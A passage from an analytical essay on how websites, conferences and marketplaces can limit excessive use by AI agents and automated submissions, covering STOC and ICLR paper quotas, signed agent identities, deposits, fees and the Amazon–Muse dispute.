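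Tracing works only when accounts send money or goods to a common destination and a single party can see the transfers. Web crawlers and mass-produced bug reports cause harm without moving money or goods, so there are no transfers to trace. Shared addresses and payment cards can still link accounts, but they also link the accounts of family members.

Blizzard's Economy Hold has close relatives in ordinary commerce, where a marketplace can delay a seller's payment until the buyer receives the goods. A hold is worthwhile when

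p × L > (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance that a flagged transaction is abusive, L is the loss that the hold would prevent, and d is what the delay costs an honest customer. With a loss of 60 dollars and a delay that costs 5 dollars, a hold pays if p is 33 per cent (19.80 dollars against 3.35) but not if it is 2 per cent (1.20 against 4.90). The value of d also depends heavily on what the customer is buying. A seller can usually wait three days for 40 dollars. A family that wants the last four seats on a flight can't wait an hour, because someone else will take them.

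Payment schemes designed for agents could make it easier to decide which payments to hold. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A user who wants running shoes for less than 100 dollars signs a mandate with those limits, and another mandate records the basket and the price. If the agent buys boots for 180 dollars, the bank can compare the two mandates and see that the agent exceeded its instructions. This protects the buyer, the seller and the bank. The protocol doesn't help a shopper who missed the last pair because agents had put it in a dozen baskets, since that shopper wasn't part of the payment.

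### The STOC experiment

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its committee reviews submissions, mostly with volunteers, and selects papers for presentation. For 2027, it has combined a quota with named responsibility.

In a document on the new rules, STOC's committee explains that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expected too many papers for its 99 members to discuss properly, more mediocre work, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. Each extra paper takes its author very little effort but uses hours of other people's time, much like the many bug reports that software maintainers receive.

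The committee decided to let authors use language models if they disclose substantive use, and to let reviewers use them too. According to the STOC call for papers, the listed authors must all be human and take full responsibility for the contents. Nobody may be listed on more than five submissions. Every paper is public and carries its authors' names, whether or not the committee accepts it. The authors must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk explaining the work.

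The public list that STOC posted after the November deadline had 1,665 papers, more than double the roughly 800 that each of the two previous conferences received. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without its new rules.

The quota may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions also rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two related conferences whose figures the STOC committee already had when it wrote its explanation. AI tools may have improved further before STOC's deadline.

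A limit per person was never likely to hold the total down. The largest number of papers it permits is

M = q × A / k

where q is the limit, A is the number of people who submit, and k is the average number of authors on a paper. With 3,000 people and three authors to a paper, a limit of five allows 5,000 papers. The limit stops only those who would have submitted more than five. At least one author reached it, with five consecutive papers near the top of the list. If many others go from one paper to two, or submit for the first time, the total can double without anyone reaching the limit.

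ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, has tried a quota aimed more directly at the external cost. Its *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* limit everyone to 20 papers, a rule that would have affected fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors the year before. A stricter rule allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. According to ICLR, such papers made up about 20 per cent of submissions in 2026, when the conference received about 20,000 in all. If each paper needs four reviews, those 4,000 papers required 16,000 reviews, all from other people. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors.

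Even with these limits, ICLR's submissions tripled to 60,000, by the STOC committee's count. ICLR also admits that its rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or give away their names as co-authors on papers they did not work on. Such "gift authorships" spread one party's activity over several identities, as a gold farm's extra accounts do. But a researcher's name is much harder to replace than a free RuneScape account, and the 20-paper limit restricts how many papers one person can lend their name to.

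STOC's video requirement may do more than its quota because it adds work to each submission. The STOC video instructions require an author to present on camera and don't allow AI-generated presentations. If all 1,665 papers had a 25-minute talk, authors would have to record almost 700 hours of them. Learning a paper well enough to explain it takes more effort than recording the talk, and that effort falls mainly on authors who don't understand their own work. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks. The committee treats any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn. The list of 1,665 predates that deadline, so the number left for review may be considerably lower.

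The instructions also let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merit. A nervous speaker with a correct proof could lose a place to a fluent one with a weaker result. Authors can ask for an exception by email, which helps those who know in advance that the format will be a problem.

The quota and the video work at all only because each author has one public name with a reputation attached. To test whether they work well, the committee could publish how many papers it lost at the video deadline, and whether authors with four or five submissions had a larger share rejected than authors with one.

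### Signed identities for agents

A website can apply a quota to agents only if it can tell which requests belong together. The traditional tool is robots.txt, a file that lists, for each named crawler, the parts of the site it should stay out of. Compliance is voluntary. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse gave no name that Amazon could have put in the file. Amazon evidently recognised Muse some other way, since it showed the popup.

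Even when an agent gives a name, another program can copy it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, that would replace the name with a signature. The agent's company creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a Signature-Agent header with the directory's location. The receiving site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A program without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so it can't pass for the company's agent by copying its name.

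The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, has been working on the idea since May 2025, when Meunier (2025) introduced two drafts to one of its groups. A blog post, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's deadline for submitting its specifications for approval. On 1 September the document by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, was still a draft, version 00. According to the same post, Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic to many websites, already checks these signatures.

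A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a card on which a company declares its agent's purpose and expected request rate. A site could compare the declared rate with its logs and slow down any agent that exceeds it.

These schemes identify only the company behind an agent, which isn't specific enough for many purposes. If a million people use one company's agent and all their requests carry the same signature, a restaurant can't tell whether two bookings came from one person or two. If it blocks the signature because a few hundred users book extra tables, it also turns away the agent's other users. To apply a quota fairly, the restaurant would need a separate code for each user, which the company could issue without revealing the user's name.

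Companies also need a reason to sign. If an undeclared agent gains V from access to a site, and the site catches it with probability s and then imposes a loss of F, hiding is worth

(1 − s) × V − s × F

With V at 10 dollars, s at 20 per cent and F at 5 dollars, hiding is worth 7 dollars to the company. A site can persuade it to sign by giving declared agents slower access worth 8 dollars. If a site blocks every declared agent, the company gains nothing by declaring and will hide as long as hiding has any value. Amazon has asked agents to operate openly, but Perplexity had good reason to think that a declared Assistant would lose access altogether. Declared identity carries over where sites treat declared agents better than hidden ones, which Amazon hasn't offered to do.

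### Fees, deposits and penalties

Jagex's tax on market sales had little effect on gold farming, partly because it was small and applied equally to every seller. A fee can be much more precise when the site charges for the action that causes the harm. In the earlier crawler example, a charge of 0.1 cents for each page the server has to build from scratch would cover the cost, and a company that didn't think the page was worth 0.1 cents would stop requesting it. The site wouldn't need to know whether the visitor was a program, but it would need a cheap way to collect very small payments.

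A refundable deposit has the same effect for bookings. If a late cancellation costs the restaurant 20 dollars and every booking requires a 20-dollar deposit, a customer who uses only one of the five tables their agent reserved loses 80 dollars, while someone who booked one table and falls ill on the day loses 20. The deposit also deters people who don't have 20 dollars to spare for a week, whether or not they use an agent. A service could waive it for customers who have kept their last few bookings.

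Game operators also punish players who buy gold. A similar penalty on an agent's principal will work if the principal can be found and can change what the agent does. A customer who tells an agent to hold ten tables meets both conditions. But when a customer asks Muse for a phone charger, Meta decides whether Muse identifies itself, so a penalty for hiding Muse's identity should fall on Meta. If Amazon closed the customer's account instead, it would punish the party with the least control over the problem.

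The Ninth Circuit's ruling supports the opposite conclusion, since it treats the user as the one who accesses the site. But it concerns a law against hacking and leaves tort claims open. A court deciding who should pay for an overloaded server could still consider who set the rate of requests.

### Separate channels

Many websites already give programs separate access through an API, which supplies machine-readable data and limits how often each user can request it. Whether this protects other users depends on whether one visitor's use leaves less for another. A crawler that downloads a complete copy of an encyclopedia from a separate server takes nothing from people reading the main site, and the owner doesn't have to generate thousands of rarely read pages one by one.

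A separate channel for agents would not, however, reduce crowding at a restaurant if it sold from the same 40 tables as the ordinary website. The restaurant would also have to divide the tables, perhaps with 10 for agents and 30 for everyone else. It could release any tables the agents hadn't booked by five o'clock, so that fewer stood empty. Some customers would then use an undeclared agent to book from the larger pool, just as a gold farm would put undeclared bots on the server where prices are higher. Limiting each customer to one table at a time would prevent much of this without any test for automation.

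### Gatekeeping, privacy and dependence on agents

Amazon has launched its own agents, so the power to exclude other companies' agents also gives it power over competitors. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others argued in a brief that competition would suffer if website owners could police the tools people use to reach them (EFF, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

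Amazon's case for control is strongest on security. It objects that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, though Meta said in its launch announcement that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. A spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Amazon's other objections have less to do with harm to outsiders. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. That may reduce Amazon's sales, but it doesn't make the store worse for other shoppers. Smith found only weak evidence for the related claim that Amazon would lose customers' goodwill because the Assistant failed to choose the best price or delivery.

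A player who dislikes Jagex's rules can play another game. Sellers and shoppers who depend on a dominant marketplace have fewer alternatives, so the marketplace should have to give better reasons for its rules. It could publish the harm that each restriction prevents, such as server load or late cancellations, and apply the same limits to its own agents. A regulator could then check whether a rival's agent lost access because it caused harm or because it competed with the marketplace.

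Methods that need more information about agents also reveal more about the people who use them. To find a customer who holds tables through three booking services, the services would have to compare records that show where people eat and with how many others. If each customer had the same code on every website, any group of websites could combine their records into a history of that customer's meals. A different code for each website would prevent this, but it would also hide the extra bookings. As a compromise, the services could share only a temporary customer code for each evening, which would reveal a double booking and expire the next day. Agents themselves raise a similar concern, since Perplexity's Assistant already sends the company screenshots of what its users see.

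Blocking agents does the most harm to people who can't easily do the task by hand. Someone who can't hold a mouse steady may rely on an agent to buy groceries, and telling them to use the ordinary website doesn't help. MDY made a similar argument for Glider, but a game would have found it hard to make an exception for players with limited motor skills without also permitting farming. A shop can make such an exception more easily, because it can admit the agent and still limit how many delivery slots each customer may hold.
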